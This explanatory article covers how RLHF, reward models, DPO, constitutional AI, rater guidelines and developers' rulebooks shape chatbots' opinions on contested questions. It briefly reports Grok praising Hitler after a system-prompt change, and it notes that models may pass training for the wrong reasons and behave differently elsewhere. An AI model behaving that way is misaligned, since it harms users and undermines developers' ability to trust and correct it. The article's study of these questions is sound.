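# Where the value judgements and opinions of RLHF-trained language models come from

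## How human judgements are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to give answers that people prefer. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers use RLHF and related methods to turn language models into assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In the classic version, people compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers by how much people would prefer them, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that score well. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to several older fields, including economics, philosophy and optimal control (the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal).

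Some questions that people ask a chatbot have no right answer, or at least none that anyone can look up. Suppose a user asks, "Should my city ban cars from the centre?" Answer A might be, "Yes. Streets without cars are quieter and safer, and that matters more than the inconvenience to drivers." Answer B might be, "No. Many people who work in the centre have no other practical way to get there, and shutting them out would be unfair." A trained chatbot could give either answer, or one in between that supports neither. Which one it gives depends on decisions by many people, most of whom never thought about this city or its traffic.

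### Facts, value judgements and opinions

Both answers mix different sorts of claim. "Streets without cars are quieter" is a factual claim that a sound meter can test. "That matters more than the inconvenience to drivers" is a value judgement, which is a claim that something is good, bad, right, wrong, better or worse. An opinion is a position on a question of morals, politics or taste that evidence alone does not settle. Examples are "the city should ban cars" and "the old trams were prettier than the new ones".

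These categories overlap but are not the same. "Insulin works better than aspirin for diabetes" ranks one thing above another, but once people agree that the aim is to control blood sugar, trials settle the question, and it would be odd to call the claim an opinion. People may argue fiercely about "The ban will be popular within five years", but it is a prediction that a poll in five years will settle. Sometimes a single word expresses the judgement. "The council's heavy-handed ban cut traffic by a fifth" reports a number, but "heavy-handed" also condemns the policy, which a reader who checks only the number will miss.

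*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It calls a question value-laden if answering it requires a normative judgement and not just recall of facts. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is value-laden, unlike "What is the current immigration rate?" The paper classifies an answer's stance, or the position it takes, as support, neutral or oppose. Answer A supports the car ban and answer B opposes it.

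Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true. Some think that "cruelty is wrong" states a fact, while others think that it expresses an attitude, or that all such sentences are false. This disagreement does not affect the evidence about where a model's judgements come from, such as how many people preferred a particular answer or how often a model gives it.

### Learning to write an answer

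The developer first trains a base model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection. Given the question about cars, the base model may continue with a yes, a no, or three more questions like those on a web forum, each with a probability that reflects the text it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the people who wrote this text had a wide variety of goals, priorities and skills. These people unknowingly determine which views appear in the training text and how often, although the developer chooses which text to keep.

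Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the example answers, and the fine-tuning set contained about 13,000 prompts. Training made the model more likely to give those answers to those prompts. If a contractor answers "yes" to a question like the one about cars, the model becomes more likely to answer "yes" to that question, and perhaps to similar ones.

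OpenAI chose its contractors partly by testing how well they recognised and handled sensitive prompts, and partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers on a labelling task. Most of the questions came from customers trying out the models through an OpenAI web interface. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* of his online course on the subject that other strong language models now write most of the example answers. In those cases, the wording comes from a model the developer has chosen to imitate instead of from a contractor.

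### From rankings to a score

Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, so in the next step people only compare answers. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers use preferences when there is no right answer to check against. For InstructGPT, a rater (a person whom the developer pays to compare or score answers) ranked between four and nine answers to one prompt. Each ranking gives a set of paired comparisons, six for four answers and 36 for nine. The rater decides which answer is better, but the developer has already chosen the raters and their written instructions, and its models have generated the answers. A rater cannot prefer an even-handed answer about cars if the models did not generate one.

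Training uses little of this judgement. Lambert notes in his textbook that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in the comparison may be wrong. Some developers let raters say how strongly they prefer one answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, but reduce the result to a win or loss before training. The reason for the choice is usually lost too. A rater may pick answer A because she favours the ban, or because she opposes it but thought A was better written.

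From these wins and losses the developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

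This probability is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. As the difference grows, the response with the higher reward becomes closer to certain to be chosen. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 0 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 5 and 6.

Suppose ten raters compare the two answers about cars and seven prefer A. The formula must then return 0.7, which it does when the gap between the rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Training reaches this gap by penalising the reward model for each recorded choice. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. With seven choices for A and three against, the total penalty is smallest at a gap of 0.85. A five-to-five vote would give a gap of zero, and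 a nine-to-one vote a gap of about 2.2.

The example of ten raters judging one pair is idealised, because OpenAI paid for only one contractor's verdict on most comparisons to save money. The reward model therefore learns from single verdicts on many questions, rather than from a seven-to-three vote on cars, and has to generalise from one question to another. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some raters and tested them on the rest, the models predicted about 70% of the unseen raters' choices, so most of what they had learned also applied to other raters in this small workforce.

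The formula also does not distinguish uncertainty within each person from disagreement between people, a difference that matters for opinions. The gap is 0.85 if ten people would each pick A seven times out of ten, and it is also 0.85 if seven people firmly support the ban and three oppose it just as firmly. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it conceals more when the raters belong to groups that conflict.

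### From a score to an answer

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them in place of human raters, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the algorithm and about 31,000 prompts.

Pushed without limit, this process would find text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which for InstructGPT was the fine-tuned model and not the raw base model. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the distance between the new model and the starting one. Distance here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence: take the logarithm of the new probability of an answer divided by its old probability, and average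 this over the answers that the new model gives. The best possible trade-off has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(s × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to make all probabilities add up to one. The number s is the strength of optimisation. It equals 1/β in the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, so a weak penalty means a large s. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) also uses the symbol β, but there it multiplies the reward and equals s.

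Lambert derives the exponential line by line. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging shows that maximising it is the same as minimising the distance between the new model and the distribution on the right-hand side of the formula, apart from a term that does not depend on the new model. This distance reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical.

Suppose that the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and ignore all other answers for the moment. A reward gap of ln(7/3) multiplies the odds of A by (7/3) to the power s. At s = 1 the odds become 7 to 3, and the trained model gives answer A 70% of the time, exactly matching the vote. At s = 3 the odds are 343 to 27, and the model gives answer A about 93% of the time. The starting point matters too:

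| Answer A before training | After training, s = 1 | After training, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 76% |
| 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Training can therefore turn a divided vote into nearly uniform answers. If the model was equally likely to give either answer beforehand and s = 3, about 93 of every 100 users who ask will read that the city should ban cars, and none will learn that three in ten raters preferred the opposite answer. If the model leaned heavily against the ban beforehand and s = 1, it will still mostly answer against it, even though most raters preferred the answer in favour.

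For factual questions, amplifying the majority's preference is much of the purpose of training. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which a developer wants the model to know about but not to assert in half of its answers. If seven in ten raters pick the correct answer, raising that 70% to 93% or more in the model's answers is an improvement. There is no agreed correct answer on the car ban for the vote to approximate. The formula has no term that distinguishes the two cases, so it also turns a majority opinion on the ban into something like the model's official position.

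The answer a model gives nearly every time need not be partisan. Suppose there is also an answer C that sets out both sides, and that seven in ten raters prefer it to A and seven in ten prefer it to B. If the model starts by giving each answer a third of the time, then at s = 3 it will give C about 86% of the time. Whether raters favour such an answer depends on their own tastes and on what the developer has told them to value.

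The algebra above describes an end point that real training only approaches. Real models choose among countless possible answers, and real reward models make mistakes. Developers also include the penalty partly to keep the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, so a cautious developer can keep s low. Experiments are needed to find out how far trained models amplify the opinions in their data.

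### Doing without the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward for an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. When this is put into the Bradley-Terry formula, the constant cancels because the formula depends only on the difference between rewards. The formula then expresses the chance that a rater prefers A to B entirely in terms of how much training has raised or lowered the model's own probabilities for A and B.

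The developer can then train the language model directly on the stored comparisons, as if it were learning to classify which answer the raters preferred. In the car example, training adjusts the probabilities of the two answers until the implied reward gap reaches 0.85. If the answers start out equally likely, that again means 70% for answer A at s = 1 and 93% at s = 3. The result still depends on the raters' choices and the developer's choice of penalty, but the procedure is simpler. That simplicity made DPO popular. Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 are among the models whose developers used it.

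DPO and PPO can produce different results in practice. Plain DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, often from earlier or different models, whereas PPO scores answers the model writes during training. DPO also optimises only the margin between the chosen and the rejected answer, so it can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert reports that researchers suspect the lost probability goes to answers outside the training data, though how much this matters is not well understood. In the car ban example, this would mean a shift towards a third answer that no rater compared.

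### What current training mixes in

Training has become messier since InstructGPT's three-step sequence of 2022. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, supervised fine-tuning now relies largely on synthetic data, meaning text that a model at least partly wrote, and comparisons come from both people and models. Having a model make the comparisons, usually by applying written principles, is called AI feedback. One obvious reason to use it is cost: Lambert estimates $1 to $10 or more for a human comparison and less than a cent for a model's. He also passes on a rule of thumb that human comparisons are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's are consistent but have biases that are hard to see. On contested questions, human comparisons may be more biased than this rule suggests, since raters from similar backgrounds can lean the same way.

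Some newer methods label one answer in each pair as preferred without comparing the two. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, the developers took the preferred answers from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected answers from a very small one. This may work well for general quality, but on a question like the car ban, the larger model's stance counts as preferred, whatever it is.

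Developers also use rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for a single prompt. A model often writes the rubric, and a model then marks answers against it. If a rubric for the car question included "explains the effect on people who have to drive", it would favour some answers over others before the language model had written any.

Developers still use human raters. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that workers on data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It says that training after the text-prediction stage aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how the model should behave. Lambert writes that leading developers guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the balance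 between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a person or another model judged the answers that shaped a chatbot's opinion on car bans.

### Where values can enter

Ouyang and colleagues attribute a model's final behaviour to the underlying model and its training data, the fine-tuning data, and the training method. Each of these contains several decisions, and values can enter through any of them:

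- the text that the base model learns to predict, and the developer's filtering of it
- the prompts that the developer collects for later training
- the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the people or models that write them
- the selection of raters
- the instructions that raters follow, and how they apply them
- the set of answers that raters get to compare
- the reduction of many people's choices to one score
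- the language model from which the developer builds the reward model
- the written principles, rubrics and judging models behind AI feedback
- the developer's rulebook, where it guides any of these steps
- the training algorithm, its strength, and the point at which the developer stops
- the background instructions that a developer or business adds when it puts the finished model to use

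## What raters and models are told to value

Companies write down what they consider a good answer. Raters follow guidelines, models that judge answers apply written principles, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish general statements of how their models should behave. All of these texts contain value judgements, some stated openly and others implied by a definition or a list of topics. Companies usually keep rater guidelines private, and the public knows about two of the most discussed sets only because journalists obtained them.

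### Guidelines for raters

Guidelines affect a model's opinions through the scores that raters give. If a guideline classes a kind of statement as harmful, raters who follow it give lower scores to answers containing it. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, the AI accountability researcher Aaron Snoswell describes these guidelines as detailed manuals of a developer's preferred ethical stances, which human reviewers or AI systems use to evaluate answers.

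In September 2025 Politico described the guidelines that Apple's contractor TransPerfect used to rate answers from Apple's models. About 200 people in Barcelona did this work, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. Politico compared a version in use from 2024 to early 2025 with one Apple issued in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the US presidency.

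The older version classed intolerance as harmful behaviour. It said intolerance included discrimination, prejudice and bigotry, and was marked by "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality" (quoted in MobileSyrup, 2025). The March version dropped this definition and a mention of systemic racism, but still treated discrimination as harmful. It also called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "controversial" and added DEI policies to a list of sensitive topics, along with vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan. The list already covered LGBTQ+ rights, gun control and disputed territories in general.

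These edits change how a rater should judge an opinion. Apple could, for example, change how answers about diversity programmes are rated without stating a position on those programmes. Suppose a user asks whether a firm should end its diversity programme, and the model answers, "Yes, employers should ignore group identity altogether." Under the 2024 text, a rater could read this as reluctance to embrace diversity and mark it as harmful. Under the 2025 text, the rater would have reason to ask whether the answer gave enough context and evidence, which the label "controversial" calls for, according to AppleInsider. An answer that defended the programme as a matter of fairness would probably have passed easily in 2024, but would face the same demand for context in 2025.

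Vaccines are a harder case because many questions about them have factual answers. A rater who sees vaccines on a list of sensitive topics, with no further guidance, might insist on good evidence or might reward an answer that gives unsupported doubts as much space as trial results.

Politico also reported that Apple wanted closer attention paid to answers about Trump's supporters and about Apple itself. AppleInsider, which is sceptical of Politico's interpretation, mentions a request to flag content that might disparage Apple executives. It also notes that references to Trump rose from three to eleven in the 125-page document, although 9to5Mac says the model's intended behaviour towards him did not change. Apple's interest in its own reputation helped determine which answers got a second look, though flagging an answer is different from marking it down.

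Both companies rejected the report. Apple said claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false" and that it regularly updates the topics it tests. TransPerfect's president, Phil Shawe, said the firm had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. In these statements, neither company denied any specific edit. AppleInsider accepts the companies' distinction between guidelines and policy, and sees the March version as routine maintenance by a company that has kept its own diversity programmes. It may be right about Apple's motives, which can't be determined from the edits. But raters work from the guidelines, so changing them can affect ratings whatever the motive, and whether or not Apple calls it a policy change.

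The ratings' effect on the models is less clear. Apple said it trains its own models and uses outside vendors to evaluate them. 9to5Mac points out that researchers can use such evaluations to fine-tune or retrain a model. If Apple used the ratings only for testing, the guidelines would influence the models' opinions less directly, for example by affecting which version Apple chose to release.

The guidelines at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were more openly political. Business Insider reported in February 2025 on the documents that xAI gave its "tutors", the people who rate answers from its chatbot, Grok. By Snoswell's account, xAI told them to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that xAI instructed reviewers to challenge answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. The documents also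 included the principles that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" and should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

A supporter of almost any party could accept those two principles, because they leave the tutor to decide when one side has no merit. The instruction to look for "woke ideology" is different, because only one side of politics is likely to commit that fault. If ten answers in a batch slant unfairly to the left and ten to the right, tutors looking for a left-wing slant might catch eight of the left-slanting answers and three of the right-slanting ones. Training a balanced model on their marks would then push it to the right.

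Musk argues that chatbots do not start out balanced. According to Built In, he has accused other companies of letting "woke" political correctness get in the way of truth and said that xAI aims for "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". If chatbots do lean left before the tutors see their answers, a one-sided search for slant could bring them closer to the middle. But xAI could not tell from the results when to stop, because tutors who look mainly for one kind of slant will keep finding more of it than of the other.

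xAI has also given Grok political instructions through its system prompt, the background text that a developer places before each conversation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a change over the 4 July weekend of 2025. xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The full instruction added that such claims should be well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X.

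Snoswell thinks the new wording was probably a key factor, while Musk blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts". Grok had also learned partly from posts on X, so we can't isolate the effect of the new wording. The episode does show how a system prompt differs from a guideline for tutors. The prompt applies to every answer as soon as the developer changes it, while the guideline has no effect until the company trains on the tutors' ratings.

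### Principles for a judging model

Anthropic introduced the best-known form of AI feedback, constitutional AI, in 2022. The "constitution" was then a short list of principles in plain English. The method had two stages. In the first, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answers using one of the principles, and rewrote them. To complete this stage, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers.

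The second stage produced comparisons like those that human raters make:

1. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to a prompt.
2. A program picked one principle at random from the list.
3. A judging model received the prompt, both answers and the principle, laid out as a multiple-choice question about which answer was better.
4. The program recorded the probability that the judging model gave to each choice. This became the training label.
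5. Anthropic trained a reward model on these labels, which concerned harmlessness, together with human comparisons of helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning followed, as in ordinary RLHF.

The choice of principle can reverse the label for the same question and pair of answers. In the car ban example, answer A supports the ban and answer B opposes it. A judging model will probably pick A if the principle is "Choose the answer that shows more concern for public health", and B if it is "Choose the answer that interferes less with how people live and work".

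Suppose the judging model gives A a probability of 80% under the health principle and 20% under the liberty principle. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the first label corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of A, and the second to an equal gap in favour of B. If the program picks the two principles equally often, the labels average 50% and the gap disappears. If the list has two health principles for every liberty principle, the average is 60% and the gap is about 0.41 in favour of A. The mix of principles on the list therefore affects the reward in much the same way as the mix of opinions among raters, and the developer chooses both.

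The label also depends on how the judging model interprets the principle. "Public health" could include the stress of a longer commute, which would help B. The model learned what such phrases mean from its own training, so the people who wrote its training text, and anyone who rated its earlier answers, still have some influence on a comparison that no human makes.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its short list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains its reasons. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as teaching the chatbot "how to think, not just what to do". *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. When a judging model applied one short principle, an outsider who knew the principle could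 make a good guess at why an answer had won, but this is harder when the judge has weighed many considerations from a long document.

In a November 2025 post on political even-handedness, Anthropic said that it also uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that come closer to a set of character traits written in the first person. These include avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people could disagree, and answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Others are keeping a professional reticence about personal opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control, and not using rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views.

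This training rewards Claude for not stating a view on abortion, whichever view it might otherwise have expressed. That does not necessarily remove a leaning the model picked up earlier, because a model could learn not to state a position and still favour one side in its choice of words or the order of its arguments.

### What two rulebooks ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the most detailed public rulebooks, and they start from different ideas of what a model should be. OpenAI wants its models to follow a "chain of command", in which its own fixed rules outrank instructions from businesses that build on the model, and those outrank users' instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously.

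Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues say they generally prefer cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because narrow rules can teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model required to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn to put protecting itself above helping the user. They acknowledge that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate.

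Despite this difference, the two companies want similar behaviour on many contested questions:

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Give context "without taking a stance", but say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong | Be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" and weigh the values at stake in each case |
| Contested politics | Describe the significant views fairly and give the strongest arguments for each | Provide balanced information, use neutral terms, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request |
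| Settled facts | Rely on the best-supported evidence and avoid false neutrality | Stay accurate and comprehensive even when the subject is politically sensitive |
| The model's own opinions | Claim to have none, or describe the disagreement | Generally avoid offering political opinions that nobody asked for |

OpenAI (2025) explains its rules with examples of good and bad answers. The assistant should stay neutral on whether euthanasia should be legal, but it should say that slavery and genocide are wrong. It should also answer directly when there is no moral ambiguity. For example, it should say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, or whether misgendering one person would be acceptable to stop a nuclear war.

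Other examples concern tone. A user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI rejects an answer that calls adoption the better choice and lists ethical reasons, because its moralistic tone might put off people with valid reasons to go to a breeder. Another user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI approves a reply that begins "Absolutely!" and calls the celebration a meaningful way to honour history, and rejects one that dwells on the nation's failings and the work still to be done for marginalised groups.

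The user in the second case wants reassurance, so a lecture would be a poor response. But the approved answer also contains a value judgement, because it treats patriotic celebration as good and leaves out criticism that some Americans would consider essential. OpenAI chose the judgement it expects to fit the occasion.

Askell and colleagues give Claude fewer verdicts of this kind. They list, without ranking, values that it may have to weigh against each other, including political freedom, privacy, the protection of vulnerable groups, and the welfare of animals and all sentient beings. They say that by good values they do not mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values". The choice of what to list still affects how a model responds. If a user asks for advice about farming, a model that has learned to consider animal welfare may mention it where a model trained on a list without it may not.

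Anthropic is more specific about politics. It wants people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair and trustworthy. It compares the reticence it wants from Claude to that of "most professionals interacting with the public". A doctor, for example, may have firm views on taxation but not bring them up during an appointment. The comparison is compatible with Claude having political opinions that it doesn't share.

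When a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, OpenAI allows it to reply, "I don't have any opinions on that", or to say only that it believes the topic is complex. If a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, it may flip an imaginary coin. These replies avoid influencing the user, but "I don't have any opinions" is a questionable description of a model that OpenAI has trained to call slavery wrong. The model might also favour one side of the affirmative action debate if its instructions did not prevent it.

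Both companies let others change these defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model gives a plain "No" when a user asks whether it believes in the policy. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. It promises never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, its own product. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should generally accommodate businesses that want to change its political defaults, within limits. A cycling charity could therefore build a chatbot on either company's model and have it argue for the car ban every time.

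OpenAI has relied on adjustable defaults from the start. In the first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) wrote that rules "simply aren't the right tool" for deciding how to approach controversial topics. The objectivity rule described here is in the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's description of its own abilities, and OpenAI lists no changes to the objectivity rule.

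### Is neutrality a value judgement?

The developers give moral reasons for restraining their models. OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity" and says the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It also worries about its own power, because training models to obey or ignore instructions according to its view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Askell and colleagues want AI to help people see more truly "by their own lights", and think this matters more as more human thinking happens through conversations with AI.

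A company with customers in every party also benefits commercially when its model withholds opinions. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the aims of the Model Spec, though it does not give this as a reason for the objectivity rule.

The case for neutrality therefore rests on the value judgement that it is better for a chatbot to let people form their own opinions than to win them over to the right one. Someone who regards abortion as killing, or a ban on abortion as a grave injustice, may think that a widely used chatbot should say so. OpenAI concedes that its principle may be controversial because the assistant may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong.

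Applying the rule takes further judgement, because somebody has to decide which questions count as contested. One method is to count a question as contested whenever the public is divided on it. But people in the United States disagreed bitterly about slavery in 1850, so a chatbot using this method then would have stayed neutral and set out the arguments on both sides. OpenAI avoids this result by making an exception for fundamental human rights. However, people also disagree about which rights are fundamental, and many on each side of the abortion debate believe they are defending one.

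Claude should try to represent several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", but Anthropic's test similarly doesn't specify whose consensus counts. Most people in one country may consider the death penalty plainly wrong while most people in another support it. OpenAI tells its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, but these criteria can conflict when a popular belief has little evidence behind it.

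Governments can also influence what models are told to value. In July 2025 Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias. According to Michigan Public (2025), the order defines such bias as including DEI, critical race theory and "transgenderism", and Trump said that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". Apple's 2024 guidelines had treated reluctance to embrace diversity as a form of intolerance. Both texts present their positions as fairness, but an answer that warmly endorsed diversity programmes would fit Apple's guidelines well and the order badly.

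Some critics conclude that neutrality is a pretence. Snoswell argues that all AI is biased, some more visibly than others, and asks whether companies should be openly ideological. The computer scientist Jeremy Blackburn told Czopek that all models are "aligned" to some set of ideals or preferences. OpenAI nearly agrees, writing that "inherently value-laden decision-making" determines what counts as "helpful and safe".

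Neutrality is a value, as a judge's impartiality is, but a neutral answer can still be less partisan than one that takes a side. A rule of neutrality also has an advantage over a verdict, because people on both sides of a dispute can accept it. Supporters and opponents of the car ban could both accept an answer that sets out each side's best case, even though each would prefer one that agreed with them. They could not both accept a chatbot that always supported the ban.

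This defence works best where everyone agrees that the question is open, as with tax rates or traffic. It is weaker where one side considers the question settled. Someone who thinks the safety of a vaccine or the equality of a minority is beyond reasonable doubt will feel that a balanced answer concedes too much to the other side. On such questions, no approach a developer chooses will seem neutral to everyone.

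OpenAI tells its models that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself "a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo. One could object to balanced answers on similar grounds, since a user who hears both sides of a proposed car ban and remains undecided will probably do nothing, which leaves the status quo in place. But the objection is weaker here, because a balanced answer, unlike a refusal, gives the user the arguments for change.

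### Whether models follow the documents

A rulebook records what a developer wants, but models often do something else. OpenAI gives several reasons. Training may lag behind changes to its rulebook, which usually describes behaviour the company hopes to reach within about three months. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can never cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Askell and colleagues also warn that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

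Researchers can test for such gaps by turning the rules into prompts. *SpecEval* (2025) did this with specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its automated pipeline produced 2,360 prompts, collected responses from 16 models, and had language models judge whether each response complied. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average. It did worse on rules against political manipulation, while OpenAI's models tended to do better on presenting varied political opinions. A model can therefore present several political views well when asked but be less reliable at refusing to help someone manipulate voters.

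OpenAI has since published its own test. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts, with help from AI models, to cover 225 specific points in the Model Spec. A grading model received the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance meant in that case. It scored each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. The older GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

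OpenAI had changed the Model Spec since it trained the older models, which explains part of the improvement. GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model, was also the grader. If it misreads a rule, it may break the rule in its answers and then fail to mark the violation when it grades them. To guard against this, Guo and Wolfe had people label sample responses and checked the grader's verdicts against those labels, which should catch the most obvious errors.

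The test provides little evidence about any single rule. It has 596 prompts for 225 points, fewer than three per point on average, and the prompts are simple everyday requests not designed to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. A model that scores 87% overall could be neutral on euthanasia almost every time, or it could lapse often.

Anthropic prefers judgement to rules, which makes its constitution harder to test in this way. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany praises it as a meaningful contribution to transparency but notes that many parts offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. A tester can check fairly easily whether a model took a side on euthanasia, but it is much harder to check whether the model responded wisely, and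 two graders who disagree about euthanasia may also disagree about whether the response was wise.

Raters can depart from their instructions too. Only the ratings themselves would show how often raters using the TransPerfect guidelines flagged criticism of an Apple executive, or which debates xAI's tutors considered one-sided.

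## What the preference data contain

Developers publish few of the ratings they train on. Outsiders learn about preference data, the record of which answers raters preferred, mainly from OpenAI's 2022 account of its raters, a handful of public datasets, and researchers who collected their own ratings. Most of this evidence is older than today's chatbots, but it is still the best guide to what a rating means on a question like the car ban and how much of that rating is opinion.

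### InstructGPT's raters

Ouyang and colleagues hired their 40 or so contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey: 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. If the others were similar, the people who ranked InstructGPT's answers were mostly young graduates, many of whom lived far from the customers who had written the prompts.

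OpenAI's researchers also influenced how the contractors ranked answers. Screening favoured candidates who agreed with the researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement both on which texts were sensitive and on which answers were better. Once hired, contractors could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say that they aligned the model partly to their own preferences.

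The instructions also changed with the purpose of the rating. For the training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed this order and told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Many people would find it odd if a customer assistant volunteered a strong view on the car ban, so this test can favour neutral answers even though it doesn't mention politics.

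Of the reward model's training prompts that contractors had categorised, only 7.7% requested opinionated content and 1.1% a moral judgement. If those shares held for all 33,000 prompts, about 2,500 asked for an opinion and about 365 for a moral judgement. The reward model must have acquired any moral outlook from the few rankings of responses to these prompts or by generalising from other preferences, such as how raters liked a model to give advice or turn down a request.

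Raters could also mark two answers as equally good, and the rating software encouraged them to do so when the quality was similar. OpenAI dropped these ties before training, so the reward model would not learn from a rater's view that the answers for and against the car ban were equally reasonable.

Ouyang and colleagues' 73% agreement rate covers every kind of task, so it is little guide to how often raters agree on opinions. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on summaries, reports that raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion works well for summaries because people can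 find the mistake by checking the original text, but on the car ban it might only make clear why they disagree.

### Who prefers what

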